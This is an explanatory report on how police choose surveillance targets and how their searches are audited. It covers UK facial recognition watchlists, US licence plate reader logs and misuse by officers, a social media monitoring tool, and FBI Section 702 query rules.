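Live facial recognition checks passers-by against a watchlist. Retrospective facial recognition starts with one picture, such as a CCTV still of a burglar, and looks for similar faces in a large store of photographs. All forces in England and Wales have been able to search the Police National Database in this way since 2019, according to Radiya-Dixit. With operator-initiated recognition, an officer photographs someone with a phone and gets a result almost at once. Big Brother Watch (2026) criticised the Metropolitan Police in November for letting 100 officers try it on London's streets.

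| Kind of search | Whose face the software scans | What officers choose |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Everyone who passes the camera | Who goes on the list and where the cameras go |
| Retrospective | One person in a photograph | Which photograph to search and how far to trust the result |
| Operator-initiated | Someone an officer has picked out | Whom to scan |

Live deployments give officers the most time to choose whom to look for and leave the clearest records. A superintendent normally has to approve each deployment in advance, whereas an officer with a phone can pick a face in seconds. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) quotes the Mayor of London as saying that police need not make a record when they stop and speak to someone. Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, wants the Met to stop using live recognition, and much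 of her report consists of the force's own figures.

### The "who" and "where" questions in Bridges

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police after its cameras scanned crowds in Cardiff, once among Christmas shoppers and once near a protest. He lost at first but won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the judges considered who police could put on a watchlist and where they could put the cameras.

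The national guidance at the time did not tell forces what their policies should say on either point. The Court of Appeal called these gaps "the two critical defects in the current legal framework". A force could have filled them with clear published policies, but South Wales Police had not. One of its watchlist categories was people about whom officers wanted intelligence, which could cover anyone who interested the police.

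The judges also found that the force had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. They rejected the argument that scanning Bridges had been disproportionate. A force could therefore answer the ruling by writing clearer rules, even if those rules allowed long lists and frequent deployments.

The Met did roughly that, and the High Court upheld its policy in April 2026. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) argues that the challenge was framed so narrowly that it left significant questions unanswered.

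### What the national rules now require

The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, issued new guidance after Bridges. Under its *Watchlist* (2022), forces should base each list on the intelligence for that operation, keep it no longer than its purpose requires, and review it before every deployment. Officers should load the images no more than 24 hours before the cameras start, so that the list leaves out people police have already found. They should also document whether it includes anyone under 18, anyone under 13, or anyone with a disability that could affect recognition.

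Officers can list people who are wanted by the courts or suspected by police of an offence, and missing people at increased risk of harm. They can also list people who present a risk of harm to themselves or others, including financial harm. The rule on suspects sets no minimum seriousness for the offence, so officers can list someone suspected of stealing a sandwich. The campaign group Liberty (2025) wants the law to limit suspects on the lists to those sought for serious offences.

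Another category covers victims, possible witnesses and "close associates" of people police are looking for. The College says forces should use it only by exception, with a written reason. Its example is someone who takes calls from a man in hiding who is wanted for a serious sexual assault. In the example, police have already tried and failed to find the associate by less intrusive means. An officer who wanted to list the woman at the station would have far weaker grounds but would probably use this category, so an auditor should read these entries first.

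One of the College's national categories lets forces list someone who would break a court order or bail condition by being at the place where the cameras are. The Met also lists people to check whether they are obeying orders that have nothing to do with location. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) describes Oghenekaro Adeda, a registered sex offender whom a court had banned from hiding his internet history. Cameras in Lewisham picked him out, officers found a private browsing app, and he went to prison. He might have qualified for listing as a risk to others, and few people would object to checking on him. But Garbett points out that courts made many of these orders before the cameras became common, and may not have expected them to lead to street checks.

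### Children on the lists

In December 2025 Liberty Investigates, Liberty's journalism unit, reported that police had put children as young as 12 on facial recognition watchlists. According to Biometric Update's *More missing children than transparency in UK police live facial recognition watchlists*, under-18s appeared at least 1,600 times on the lists of six forces. Forces interpreted the College of Policing's rules differently, and none gave reasons for including the children.

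The 1,600 figure counts appearances on lists, so the number of children is probably smaller. The Met could not give a total but said its lists had included an average of 105 under-18s each. Garbett infers that thousands of children may have been on them. If the same 105 teenagers had been on all 231 of the Met's lists in 2025, they would account for about 24,000 appearances. If a tenth of their names had changed each time, about 2,500 children would have been listed. Without the records, nobody can tell whether the true number is closer to 105 or 2,500.

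Police say they list children because some commit serious crimes and others are missing and in danger. Hampshire police told reporters that a significant proportion of the high-risk missing people reported to them are under 18, which is a strong argument for listing those children. But missing children don't seem to explain the London figures, because Met officers told Garbett in 2026 that their lists contained no missing people. The force had also never used a missing-person hotspot as its reason for a deployment. The teenagers on London's lists were therefore probably there because police suspected them, the courts wanted them, or they were subject to conditions. Each listing may have been justified, but auditors can't check because the reasons weren't recorded.

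### What the regulator has checked

The ICO's first audit, of South Wales and Gwent police, found that their live deployments met the legal tests of necessity and proportionality, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* (2025), a barristers' newsletter. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the five forces the ICO has audited followed data protection rules better in live recognition than in retrospective searches. The ICO told forces to keep clear records of what personal information they use and where it comes from, to take retrospective images only from appropriate sources, and not to keep those images too long. The forces accepted all its recommendations at least in part, according to Winson.

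These audits mostly test how well a force manages personal data. The published findings do not give the share of sampled entries that lacked adequate support, a figure California's auditors produced for gang records. In March 2026, the ICO advised all forces to test routinely for discriminatory outcomes, including any caused by "watchlist composition". To follow that advice, a force would have to compare its watchlist with a reference population, such as everyone in the area with an outstanding warrant, and explain why any group makes up a larger share of the watchlist.

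The Met uses live facial recognition more than any other British force. Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (May 2026) cited Guardian reporting that the force had been pressing the regulator to delay an independent investigation.

### What the cameras find in London

Live facial recognition led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, according to the Met's latest annual report. More than a quarter were for violence against women and girls. The system falsely flagged ten people. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

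Radiya-Dixit warns that a low false alert rate can make a system look more accurate than it is, because most people in any crowd are not on the list. If software scans 10,000 people and produces ten matches, seven of them wrong, its false alert rate is only 0.07%, but 70% of its matches are mistakes. The Met also does well on this stricter measure. Garbett counts 1,130 arrests and 925 stops without further action in 2025, and the force reports 12 false alerts over about the same period. So probably more than 99% of the people officers stopped were correctly matched to the list.

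The 925 are harder to judge. Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that police did not want to arrest most of the people the cameras flagged. But at the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. Police could call those stops useful supervision, though the other 27 people had apparently kept to the rules and might feel punished for obeying. A target audit would have to sort the 925 by why they were listed before anyone could say how many were groundless.

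Even an arrest doesn't prove that a listing was worthwhile. Theft and similar offences were the most common reason for arrest in the annual report. Garbett also cites a 36-year-old woman whom police arrested for missing a court date over an assault in 2004, when she was probably 15. She met the listing standard because a court wanted her, so asking whether police should scan thousands of shoppers to find people like her means questioning the standard.

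Garbett also doubts that the Met tailors its lists to each operation. Nearly every list is longer than one used before it, as if officers kept adding names to a standard list. At one deployment in July 2024, the list held nearly 50 people for every face the cameras scanned. The Met says it picks names for each deployment from a wider pool, according to the purpose and place. A London-wide list makes some sense because wanted people travel. But if lists barely differ between Croydon and Richmond, the force is not choosing names for each place as the College's rules require.

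### Where the cameras go

Most London deployments are at crime hotspots, areas about 300 to 500 metres across. A place qualifies if its crime rate, or the speed at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for its local police command. In a command with 40 areas of this size, ten could qualify for having the highest crime rates and another ten for having the fastest-rising crime, and officers would decide which of the twenty to visit and how often. They can also rely on "operational experience as to future criminality", which an auditor would find harder to check than crime counts.

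The Met deployed cameras 23 times in 2023 and 231 times in 2025. From 2020, it deployed them 14 times per 100,000 residents in Croydon and 0.26 times per 100,000 in Barnet. In 2025, 145 of the 231 deployments (63%) were in wards where White people make up a smaller share of residents than the London average. Garbett sees bias in these choices of location, while the Met says it sends the cameras where crime is higher.

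The figures can't settle the dispute because they cover a ward's residents, whereas the cameras scan whoever walks through it, and in Westminster many of those people are commuters and tourists. Settling it requires knowing what share of the qualifying hotspots are in those wards. If 63% are, the Met has followed its own rule, though the rule may still burden some groups more. If only half are, officers have favoured those wards for some other reason. The force could publish the list of qualifying hotspots so that others can calculate the share.

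Met officers told Garbett that arrests made with the cameras don't count towards an area's crime rate. If so, the force avoids the simplest feedback loop in predictive policing.

Newham council voted in January 2023 to ask police not to use facial recognition there, but the Met has since deployed it in the borough 31 times. In Croydon, the force put cameras on street furniture such as lampposts for a six-month trial. It planned to do the same in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Hammersmith and Fulham council has announced face matching on 20 of its own CCTV cameras. The Met's published figures don't cover these cameras.

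The Croydon trial and one at London railway stations show how much the results depend on these choices. In Croydon, about 470,000 people passed the cameras, which produced one false alert. *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (Metropolitan Police, 2026) reports 173 arrests and a 10.5% fall in crime from the same months a year earlier, though that comparison can't separate the cameras' effect from everything else that changed. The railway police scanned more than 500,000 faces, also with one false match, but made no arrests directly from the technology. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that their trial cost £320,000. The two systems had similar false match rates, so an audit of false alerts would barely distinguish them. The railway cameras may have missed people on the list, or few of those people may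 have passed through the stations.

In February 2026, Britain's Border Force scanned the faces of thousands of passengers on the ferry route between Dublin and Holyhead for 6,535 suspected immigration offenders and found none. *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes* (Ojo, 2026) puts the cost at £50,000 or more per deployment and the total scanned since November at over 10,000 faces. Police arrested two people during the operations, but the Home Office would not say whether the system played any part. With no matches, there were no groundless stops, so the burden on travellers was the scanning. The case against the pilot is that the watchlist was a poor fit for the route.

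### Shop watchlists

Shops have no equivalent of the College's rules. Staff decide who looks like a thief, and companies such as Facewatch alert other shops when that person comes in. Big Brother Watch reported that a former security guard at a shop that used Facewatch claimed colleagues had listed innocent people for "malicious reasons". The group also said that 21 people whom shops had wrongly flagged had been in contact with it over the previous year. These accounts don't show how common such listings are, but a system that relies on what shops submit has no obvious way to catch a malicious entry.

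In the best-documented case of a bad shop watchlist, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023 of misusing facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. The commission said Rite Aid had listed tens of thousands of people, often from blurred CCTV stills or phone pictures, and had encouraged security staff to add as many as possible. It also said the company had failed to test the software's accuracy before using it.

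Rite Aid's facial recognition system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed customers, searched them or told them to leave. False matches were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

Better software or stricter rules for adding people to the watchlist would have prevented some of this harm. A blurred photograph of someone who did nothing wrong doesn't belong on the list, and it also makes false matches with other people more likely.

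### The evidence that model error matters

The worst known harms from facial recognition have come from false matches rather than from who is on a watchlist. By April 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union had documented 14 wrongful arrests in the United States after police relied on false matches, and most of the people arrested were Black. Ojo reports that the fourteenth, Kimberlee Williams, lives in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. A bank investigator ran footage of a fraudster in Maryland through facial recognition, and the system returned her name. Police obtained warrants, and Williams spent six months in jail before the case against her collapsed.

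Investigators had a good reason to search for the fraudster, so a target audit would have passed the query. A perfect model would have prevented the harm to Williams. The most comparable case of harm from bad targeting is that of the man in the New York gang database lawsuit, who says a groundless listing led to two years in jail, but no court has yet accepted his account. Fourteen cases are few compared with the number of searches, and there are probably other undiscovered ones. Still, for retrospective searches, there is stronger evidence of grave harm from false matches than from badly chosen targets.

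In December 2025 a Home Office report found that the retrospective facial recognition algorithm on Britain's Police National Database was, in some circumstances, more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups in its results. The regulator, the ICO, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. Ojo, citing Liberty Investigates, writes that police had used the algorithm for years while knowing of the bias, and had lobbied to keep using it. The regulator could have acted sooner if an ordinary accuracy audit had reached it earlier.

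Essex Police stopped its live deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO. The force had reported one false alert in more than 383,000 match attempts, but Big Brother Watch noticed that it had taken its threshold from tests of a different company's software. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* describes the tests that followed. In the National Physical Laboratory's evaluation, the Essex software recognised 89% of listed people at a threshold of 55. When Cambridge researchers sent paid actors past the cameras at the same threshold, it recognised only 50.7% of those listed. False matches were extremely rare.

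In the Cambridge test, the software recognised men and Black participants more reliably than women and people from other ethnic groups. If 100 Black people and 100 White people on the watchlist walk past, and the software recognises 60% of the Black people and 45% of the White people, police will stop 60 Black people and 45 White people. More White suspects will escape if the listings are justified, and more innocent Black people will be stopped if they are groundless, even though the software identified them all correctly.

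### When bad choices and bad matches meet

Most of the wrongful arrests also involved a human decision. Nobody checked whether Williams could have been in Maryland. Police put at least seven of the 14 people in photo line-ups because the software had matched them. Witnesses sometimes pick such lookalikes too, as they did in the line-up experiment, which seems to confirm the match. Requiring officers to find separate evidence before an arrest would prevent much of this harm without changing the model.

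A bad listing can also affect someone else through a false match. In April 2026, police at a St Petersburg railway station detained Dmitry Galyanskikh, a Russian rock singer, because a system had identified him as the Ukrainian journalist Dmytro Gordon. A Russian court had sentenced Gordon in his absence to 14 years for inciting terrorism. One officer checked Galyanskikh's stubble and hair for signs of a disguise before police let him go. More accurate software would have prevented this mistake, but it would also have made it easier for Russian police to catch Gordon.

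## What do the logs of licence plate and social media searches show?

A facial recognition watchlist exists before the cameras start, so an auditor can ask to see it. But officers searching a database choose the target when they run the search, and the query log may be the only record of that choice. Police in the United States have released millions of log entries from licence plate searches, and one Oregon force released the results of automated social media searches.

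### How a shared plate network works

Automated licence plate readers are roadside cameras that photograph every passing vehicle. Software records each vehicle's plate, make, colour and other features, along with the time and place. Thousands of police agencies in 49 states can search the data of one American supplier, Flock Safety, according to Rankin and Lauer (2026) in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better about (not) giving your...*.

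A detective looking for a stolen van can put its plate on a hotlist, a watchlist for vehicles, and get an alert when a camera captures it. She can also search the stored records for every recent sighting. If she doesn't know the plate, she can search for a description, such as white vans that took a certain road that night. A "convoy" search finds vehicles that often appear near a given plate, though Have I Been Flocked?, a website about these search logs, warns that some may just happen to take the same route.

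404 Media has reported that some officers also type descriptions of people, sometimes mentioning race or signs of political views. An image recognition model then finds footage that matches the description. An auditor of these searches has to check both what the officer asked for and what the model returned.

According to the civil liberties group ACLU, 75% of Flock's police customers share their camera data nationally. A detective can therefore search thousands of agencies' cameras at once, and each agency's log records the search. A public records request to one small town can reveal what officers in other states were looking for.

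Have I Been Flocked?'s *How to Request Audit Logs* describes three kinds of log.

| Log | Whose searches it covers | Who searched, and for which plate | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation log | The agency's own officers | Officer's name and the plate | Free-text reason and case number |
| Network log | Other agencies that searched its cameras | Name of the agency, with officer and plate blanked out | Free-text reason and case number |
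| Public log | Whatever the agency publishes | A code for each user, but no plate | Reason, unless the agency removes it |

The organisation and network logs also record the time of the search, the period it covered, the number of cameras and any filters. Neither log records what the officer found or did next, so an auditor cannot calculate a hit rate from these logs alone.

### What officers typed

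The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used public records requests to obtain data on more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies logged between December 2024 and October 2025. It found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. Police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, ran at least 38 of these. In Tempe, Arizona, officers gave "ATL No Kings Protest" (ATL means "attempt to locate") as the reason for three searches across 425 networks. They seem to have been looking for any red vehicle on the road at the time.

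EFF found hundreds of protest-related searches among 12 million, or fewer than one in 12,000. But it could count only those whose stated reason mentioned a protest or something similar. About 20% of the searches it reviewed had vague reasons such as "investigation" or "suspect", which would be around 2.4 million searches. If one in a thousand of those concerned a protest, there would be another 2,400 protest-related searches. Some protest-related searches had good grounds, such as the 22 that an officer in Wichita, Kansas, ran about a tip that someone planned to cause harm during protests.

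EFF found that between June 2024 and October 2025, more than 80 agencies ran hundreds of searches whose reasons included "roma" or a slur for Romani people, often without naming a crime. Fairfax County police in Virginia ran more than 150 of them and said that detectives had to use terms already attached to the cases. Police in Palos Heights, Illinois, said their two dozen searches concerned one vehicle in a single fraud investigation. The police may have had a good reason to look for that vehicle, but they still treated ethnicity as part of the offence in how they worded the searches. Six searches in Grand Prairie, Texas, are harder to defend, because officers combined the slur with the convoy feature and named no crime.

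The ACLU reports that journalists found thousands of searches with logged reasons such as "ICE", "immigration" and "deportee". Immigration agents have also used the network through local police, who ran searches for them or lent them logins. The log lists those searches under a local officer's name, although an immigration agent chose the target.

In Texas, an official in Johnson County searched Flock's licence plate cameras twice with the note "had an abortion, search for female". The second search covered 83,345 cameras. Police described the case as a search for a missing person, but according to documents EFF obtained, deputies had opened a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus" and consulted prosecutors about charges. Flock said it had audited all searches and found no credible case of police using the system to find vulnerable women seeking healthcare. The ACLU replied that Flock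 could only have found cases in which an officer had typed that purpose as the reason for the search.

Other officers openly recorded purposes that many residents would not expect. EFF reported in 2026 that school police in Buford, Georgia, had run more than 375 searches to check whether pupils lived in the school district. These were more than half of all the plate searches the force ran between January 2025 and March 2026. The school system, which has about 6,000 pupils, said it was highly sought-after and faced "residency fraud". Police elsewhere used the readers for background checks on job applicants, and 26 agencies used them for noise complaints. An auditor who checked only whether officers had given a true reason would pass many of these searches, because the objection is to the purpose itself.

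### What a one-word reason can prove

The reason recorded in a search log is the officer's own account of why he searched. A reason that embarrasses the officer is fairly strong evidence of his purpose, because few people would type "had an abortion" as cover for something else. A conventional reason is much weaker evidence, because a detective hunting a murderer and an officer following his ex-wife could both type "investigation". The ACLU notes that in a dataset of 11.4 million searches over six months, more than 14% of the reasons were just that word. That is about 1.6 million searches.

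Words in the logs that look incriminating can be misleading. EFF removed one agency from its list of those using terms for Romani people after the agency explained that the word was someone's name. In Davidson, North Carolina, an investigator typed "Employment Background", but the police chief said the search concerned a possible breach of a protective order, which had come to light during a background check. In Spokane County, Washington, Range Media could not tell whether "TBD" meant "to be decided" or "theft by deception".

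Some of the logged reasons are meaningless. Alajaji and Maass (2026), in the EFF report *The High Crime of “LMAO”*, found entries such as "LOL" and random strings of letters. Carscoops' *Cops Used ‘LMAO,’ ‘Idk’ And Keyboard Gibberish To Justify License Plate Searches* describes one of the report's examples, in which an officer in Goshen searched 82,413 cameras and typed "idk" ("I don't know") as the reason. Several departments said the searches were legitimate, and some blamed frustration with the software. They may be right, since a careless entry does not prove that a search was groundless. But the entries do show that nobody was enforcing the rule, because any supervisor who read the log would have noticed them.

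### Officers who searched for people they knew

The Institute for Justice, which represented the Pasco County families and is suing two cities over their plate readers, catalogues misuse in *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). The database opened in August 2026 with more than 100 incidents and later grew to 279. They include officers stalking partners, searches with no police purpose, and police stops caused by camera or data errors. In Lufkin, Texas, a grand jury indicted an officer on 100 felony counts. He is accused of running over 10,000 searches on his former girlfriend and her acquaintances.

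The catalogue lists several people in one department as separate incidents, so its 279 incidents do not represent 279 departments. The count also depends heavily on who has checked the logs. Georgia, with about 3% of Americans, accounted for 57 of the first 170 incidents, according to Jarrett (2026) in *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use*. Officers there may misuse the readers more often, or Georgia's police and reporters may check the logs more closely.

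Only two of the 48 entries for September 2026 concern camera or data errors. Nearly all the others describe misuse by people with access to the system, which supports the claim that the choice of target matters more than model error. However, a catalogue of abuse is likely to attract reports of abuse, and errors can be dangerous. In Lexington, Kentucky, police came to an innocent couple's home at night with guns drawn after a camera misidentified their truck.

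*Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* analysed dozens of stalking cases from media reports and found that most came to light because the victim complained, while police discovered only a few through internal investigations. More recent cases have also been found by people reading the search logs. Reporters noticed unusual patterns in audit data from Pinellas County, Florida, and police arrested a deputy accused of searching 300 times for a woman he wanted to date.

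Extreme numbers like these are easier to spot than a case like that of a detective in Milton, Georgia. His department fired him in August 2026 after he searched for his wife's plate seven times over about two years. His lawyer says she was having medical emergencies and a phone location app had failed. His wife supports that explanation and says the internal investigation did not include her account. But he did not call a dispatcher or tell a supervisor during any of the seven episodes.

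DeFlock The USA's *Seven Searches in Milton* (2026), from a site that campaigns against licence plate cameras, describes what a local newsletter found in the city's logs. An account whose label resembled the detective's surname had run 1,329 searches, and none gave a medical emergency, a welfare check or a missing person as the reason. The newsletter could not confirm that the account was his, and the logs stop about six months before the end of the period in question, so they neither prove nor disprove the lawyer's explanation. A note made at the time of each search would have been much better evidence than an explanation given afterwards.

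### What local audits can see

The Utah broadcaster KSL asked more than 30 police agencies in November 2026 how they prevented misuse, and 23 replied. Some delete plate records after seven days, and others keep them for up to nine months. West Jordan's police audit their searches weekly, but audit schedules vary between agencies. KSL also uncovered what appears to be the first publicly known case of misuse in the state. A Tooele County detective searched for the estranged husband of a woman he was seeing and viewed 20 sightings of the man's car. The system required a case number, so he entered one from a closed case.

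Police in Little Rock, Arkansas, suspended three officers with pay in October 2026 for misuse that the Institute for Justice's entries describe only as "unspecified". Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the officers stalked someone, looked up a friend or broke a paperwork rule. FOX6's *Milwaukee police audit shows Flock camera uses, possible misuse* reports that Milwaukee's police disclosed more, releasing a sample of audit results after prosecutors charged a former officer with tracking someone he was dating.

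Bluffton, South Carolina, has stronger checks than most. Civilians audit its officers' searches every quarter, and software alerts supervisors to unusual activity. But DeFlock The USA's *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026) points out that these checks cover only the town's own accounts. It cites the network log of a rural county in North Carolina to show how much such checks could miss. In five months, 4,129 agencies ran 6,389,309 searches that included the county's cameras. Police in Houston, Texas, ran 327,222 of them.

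Those figures overstate how often outsiders looked at local drivers. A search for a Houston car that never left Texas would return nothing from North Carolina. The same search can also appear in thousands of agencies' logs, so adding up several towns' totals would count it more than once. Still, if a Houston officer searches for a Bluffton resident without good reason, Bluffton's civilian auditors cannot see the Houston case file and have no authority over the officer.

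Berkeley's police checked their network log in July 2025 and found that outside agencies had searched the city's data with the terms "ICE" and "CBP", the initials of two federal immigration agencies, according to a document from the City of Berkeley (2026). The document also describes another Californian city where a statewide search setting had been active on 29 of 30 cameras without authorisation. More than 250 agencies ran about 600,000 searches before the police chief shut the cameras down. An audit of the city's own officers would have missed these searches, so auditors also need to check the sharing settings.

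### How Flock changed the logs

In December 2025 Flock began to require officers to choose an offence type from a menu before each search. Thomas (2025), writing for Flock in *Offense Type Dropdown*, says that this makes records more consistent and oversight simpler without slowing officers down. The free-text reason became optional unless the agency requires it or the officer chooses "Other". Auditors can now count searches by offence, which was almost impossible when officers typed their own reasons. But an officer can still choose "burglary" to hide a search for his ex-wife, and officers who used to type "protest" can choose a category that doesn't mention protests. Carscoops notes that a rival product from Axon requires both a category and a written reason.

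Flock also proposed to show agencies less about each other's searches, to protect investigations and officers. In a December 2025 email, Flock executive Colwell (2025) said network logs would no longer include the free-text reason, the officer's name, the plate or the vehicle's description. Hiding plates makes sense, because a suspect could otherwise learn from a distant town's log that police were looking for his car. The reason for a search is less sensitive, and EFF relied on it to find the protest searches. However, Thomas's post says network logs still include any reason an officer enters, so the company's accounts conflict.

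Agencies can also remove reasons and case numbers from the logs they publish. Flock Safety calls this a "restoration of local autonomy", but it also lets police forces hide the entries most likely to embarrass them.

In some states, including Illinois, Flock blocks searches whose stated reason contains certain words. Illinois law bars out-of-state police from searching its plate data for immigration or abortion cases. The ACLU reports that Senator Ron Wyden called a similar arrangement for Oregon "meaningless" after his staff found the filters easy to avoid. Officers may also learn from publicity which words to avoid. In a text message that journalists obtained, one officer complained that he had lost access after someone using his account apparently typed "immigration".

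In August 2026 Flock announced stricter rules that its police customers must adopt by 1 January. Officers will have to enter a code that ties each search to a case, and software will lock out users whose searches look abnormal until their department reviews them. The standard storage period will fall from 30 days to seven, though evidence in a case can be kept longer. EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) quotes Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, as saying "They're right" about the groups that wanted compulsory case numbers.

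These changes should catch some of the worst abuse. Software that looks for unusual patterns would almost certainly flag 10,000 searches for one woman and her acquaintances. Police in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees after an optional version of the tool revealed misuse. The software would probably miss seven searches over two years. It might also learn to treat residency checks as normal in a force like Buford's, where they make up most of the searches.

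A required case code makes a search easier to check, but an auditor would still need to open the case file and see whether it contains any reason to look for the vehicle. The requirement would not have stopped the detective in Tooele County if the system accepts closed cases. A written justification with specific facts, which the FBI came to require for some of its own searches, would give the auditor more to compare with the file.

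Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice called the changes "window dressing" because police officers would still decide whom to search for. He wants judges to make that decision by issuing warrants. Warrants would put the check before the search instead of after it, but would slow down searches for a missing child or a fleeing gunman unless the law made an exception for emergencies.

### What police gain

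Police credit plate readers with finding missing people and tracking violent suspects. Rankin and Lauer mention the search for a suspect in a fatal shooting at Brown University and the arrest of a former police officer who, the authorities say, had threatened a mass shooting at a festival in Louisiana. A grand jury declined to charge the former officer. Bluffton's police say that about 50 readers have helped resolve 52 incidents since 2024, 38 of which ended in an arrest.

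These cases show that the readers can help, but not how many of the cases police would have solved anyway. Without the number of searches, nobody can calculate how many drivers officers looked up for each success. The results may also differ greatly between places. In Oak Park, Illinois, an oversight board found no evidence in 2025 that the readers had played a meaningful role in any criminal investigation since 2022. The Institute for Justice (2026) reports that in a typical reporting period, at least a third of the drivers Oak Park's police stopped after an alert were let go because of data problems. Errors therefore accounted for much of the harm there.

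### The tweets that a monitoring tool flagged in Corvallis

Police also search social media. Borradaile and Burkhardt (2020), in *Whose Tweets are Surveilled for the Police*, asked ten US agencies for logs from a monitoring tool called DigitalStakeout. Police in Corvallis, a university town in Oregon, supplied links to 7,240 posts that the tool had flagged over 13 months, with a three-month gap. The company had written the searches itself, under headings such as narcotics and terrorism, and officers never opened the results. The posts therefore show whom the company chose to flag, not whom the police did. The university's ethics board did not let the researchers study the officers' own searches.

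The company kept its keywords secret, so the researchers worked them out for the narcotics search. They collected other tweets sent from within five miles of the town over the same period, and listed the words that appeared only in flagged tweets. If a flagged tweet contained exactly one of those words, that word must have triggered the flag. For example, if the tool flagged "Best cheese in town" but ignored other tweets containing "best", "in" and "town", the keyword must be "cheese", which is also drug slang. When a tweet contained several candidates, the researchers chose the one that was most common in the flagged tweets, as long as it explained at least two of them.

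The logs for the first two months included some of the real keywords, which made it possible to test the method. It found 28 of the 36 known groups of related words. One of the words it missed was "broken", which also appeared in four tweets that the tool had not flagged, perhaps because the tool was offline. With "broken" included, the keywords accounted for 91% of the flagged tweets.

Most of the keywords were useless for finding drug crime. "Broken" flagged 184 tweets, of which 178 came from an automated weather account reporting "broken clouds". "Hop" flagged only tweets from local breweries, and "party" flagged children's parties. Of the 56 keyword groups, 15 concerned marijuana, which was legal in Oregon. The tool flagged tweets containing the keywords, as designed, so the fault was in the choice of keywords.

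The researchers also compared the race of the people flagged with that of other Twitter users who tagged their location in the area, judging race from profiles and photographs. Among 180 people flagged by the narcotics and terrorism searches, 78.9% were white, 7.2% Black and 7.8% Hispanic. Among the 788 people in the comparison group, the figures were 71.8%, 6.5% and 11.7%. The difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold, because chance would produce one at least this large about 13% of the time if the tool flagged people regardless of race.

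With only 180 flagged people, about 13 of them Black, the sample is too small to show that the tool treated everyone alike. The true Black share of flagged people could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 11%, so the tool might flag Black users at anywhere from half to 1.7 times the rate their numbers would suggest. To reliably detect a rise from the comparison figure of 6.5% to 10%, an auditor would need roughly 440 flagged people, even if the comparison figure were exact.

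The result also depends on the comparison group. In the 2010 census, 1.8% of Corvallis residents were Black, including people of mixed race. Black people were about four times as common among those flagged as among residents, but only slightly more common than among people who tagged their location on Twitter. Some of those Twitter users were probably visitors, and the researchers may have misjudged people's race. But if the gap between flagged people and residents is real, most of it arose when the company decided to search tweets with location tags, before its software looked for any keywords.

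## What happened when the FBI's searches for Americans had to be checked?

Few people check why an officer looks up a number plate, and Flock's police customers have until January to adopt compulsory case codes. The FBI already has much stricter rules for searching foreign intelligence data for an American. Staff must write down their reasons and get a lawyer's approval before the search, and the Justice Department reviews it afterwards. The FBI's record before and after those rules is some of the best evidence on whether checking searches improves them.

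### What Section 702 allows

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets the US government collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the programme's rules once a year, and the government needs no warrant for each person it targets. The law lapsed in June 2026, but collection continues under the court's latest approval. The programme had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

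Americans cannot be targets, but anyone who emails a target ends up in the data too. In 2024, the FBI received data on only 3.67% of targets. Its staff can search that data for a name, phone number or email address, including an American's. Critics call searches for Americans "backdoor searches" because the FBI would normally need a court order to intercept an American's messages directly.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) sets out the standard that each search has to meet:

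- The purpose must be to find foreign intelligence.
- The person searching must have specific facts that make the search reasonably likely to find it.
- The search terms must be reasonably designed to find it without bringing up a lot of other material.

Suppose an FBI analyst learns that a foreign spy has been emailing an engineer at an American defence company. A search for the engineer's email address would probably meet the standard. If she searched for everyone at the company, she would have no specific facts about most of them. If the engineer were called John Smith and she searched only for his name, the search would be poorly designed, because it would also return messages about other John Smiths.

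The standard depends on what the search is likely to find, not on whether the American has done anything wrong. The engineer might be a spy himself, or he might not know who is writing to him.

### How the checks grew

The Justice Department's National Security Division reviews the FBI's searches and reports violations to the court. It found no significant problems until about 2016, when improper searches began to increase. Many resulted from what the division called "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard. Staff could also run a batch search, which ran a long list of names through the database under a single justification. If an analyst vetted 5,000 people this way without specific facts about them, all 5,000 searches were improper.

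In October 2018 the court found that the FBI's rules, as staff applied them, violated both Section 702 and the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. It also criticised the FBI for not making staff write down why they searched for an American. The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) already required this.

The FBI's first response to the requirement was weak. From 2019, its software prompted staff for a reason before displaying search results, but they could pick one from a menu. In 2021 the court doubted that a menu choice counted as a written statement of facts. Flock's offence menu for licence plate searches, introduced four years later, has the same weakness.

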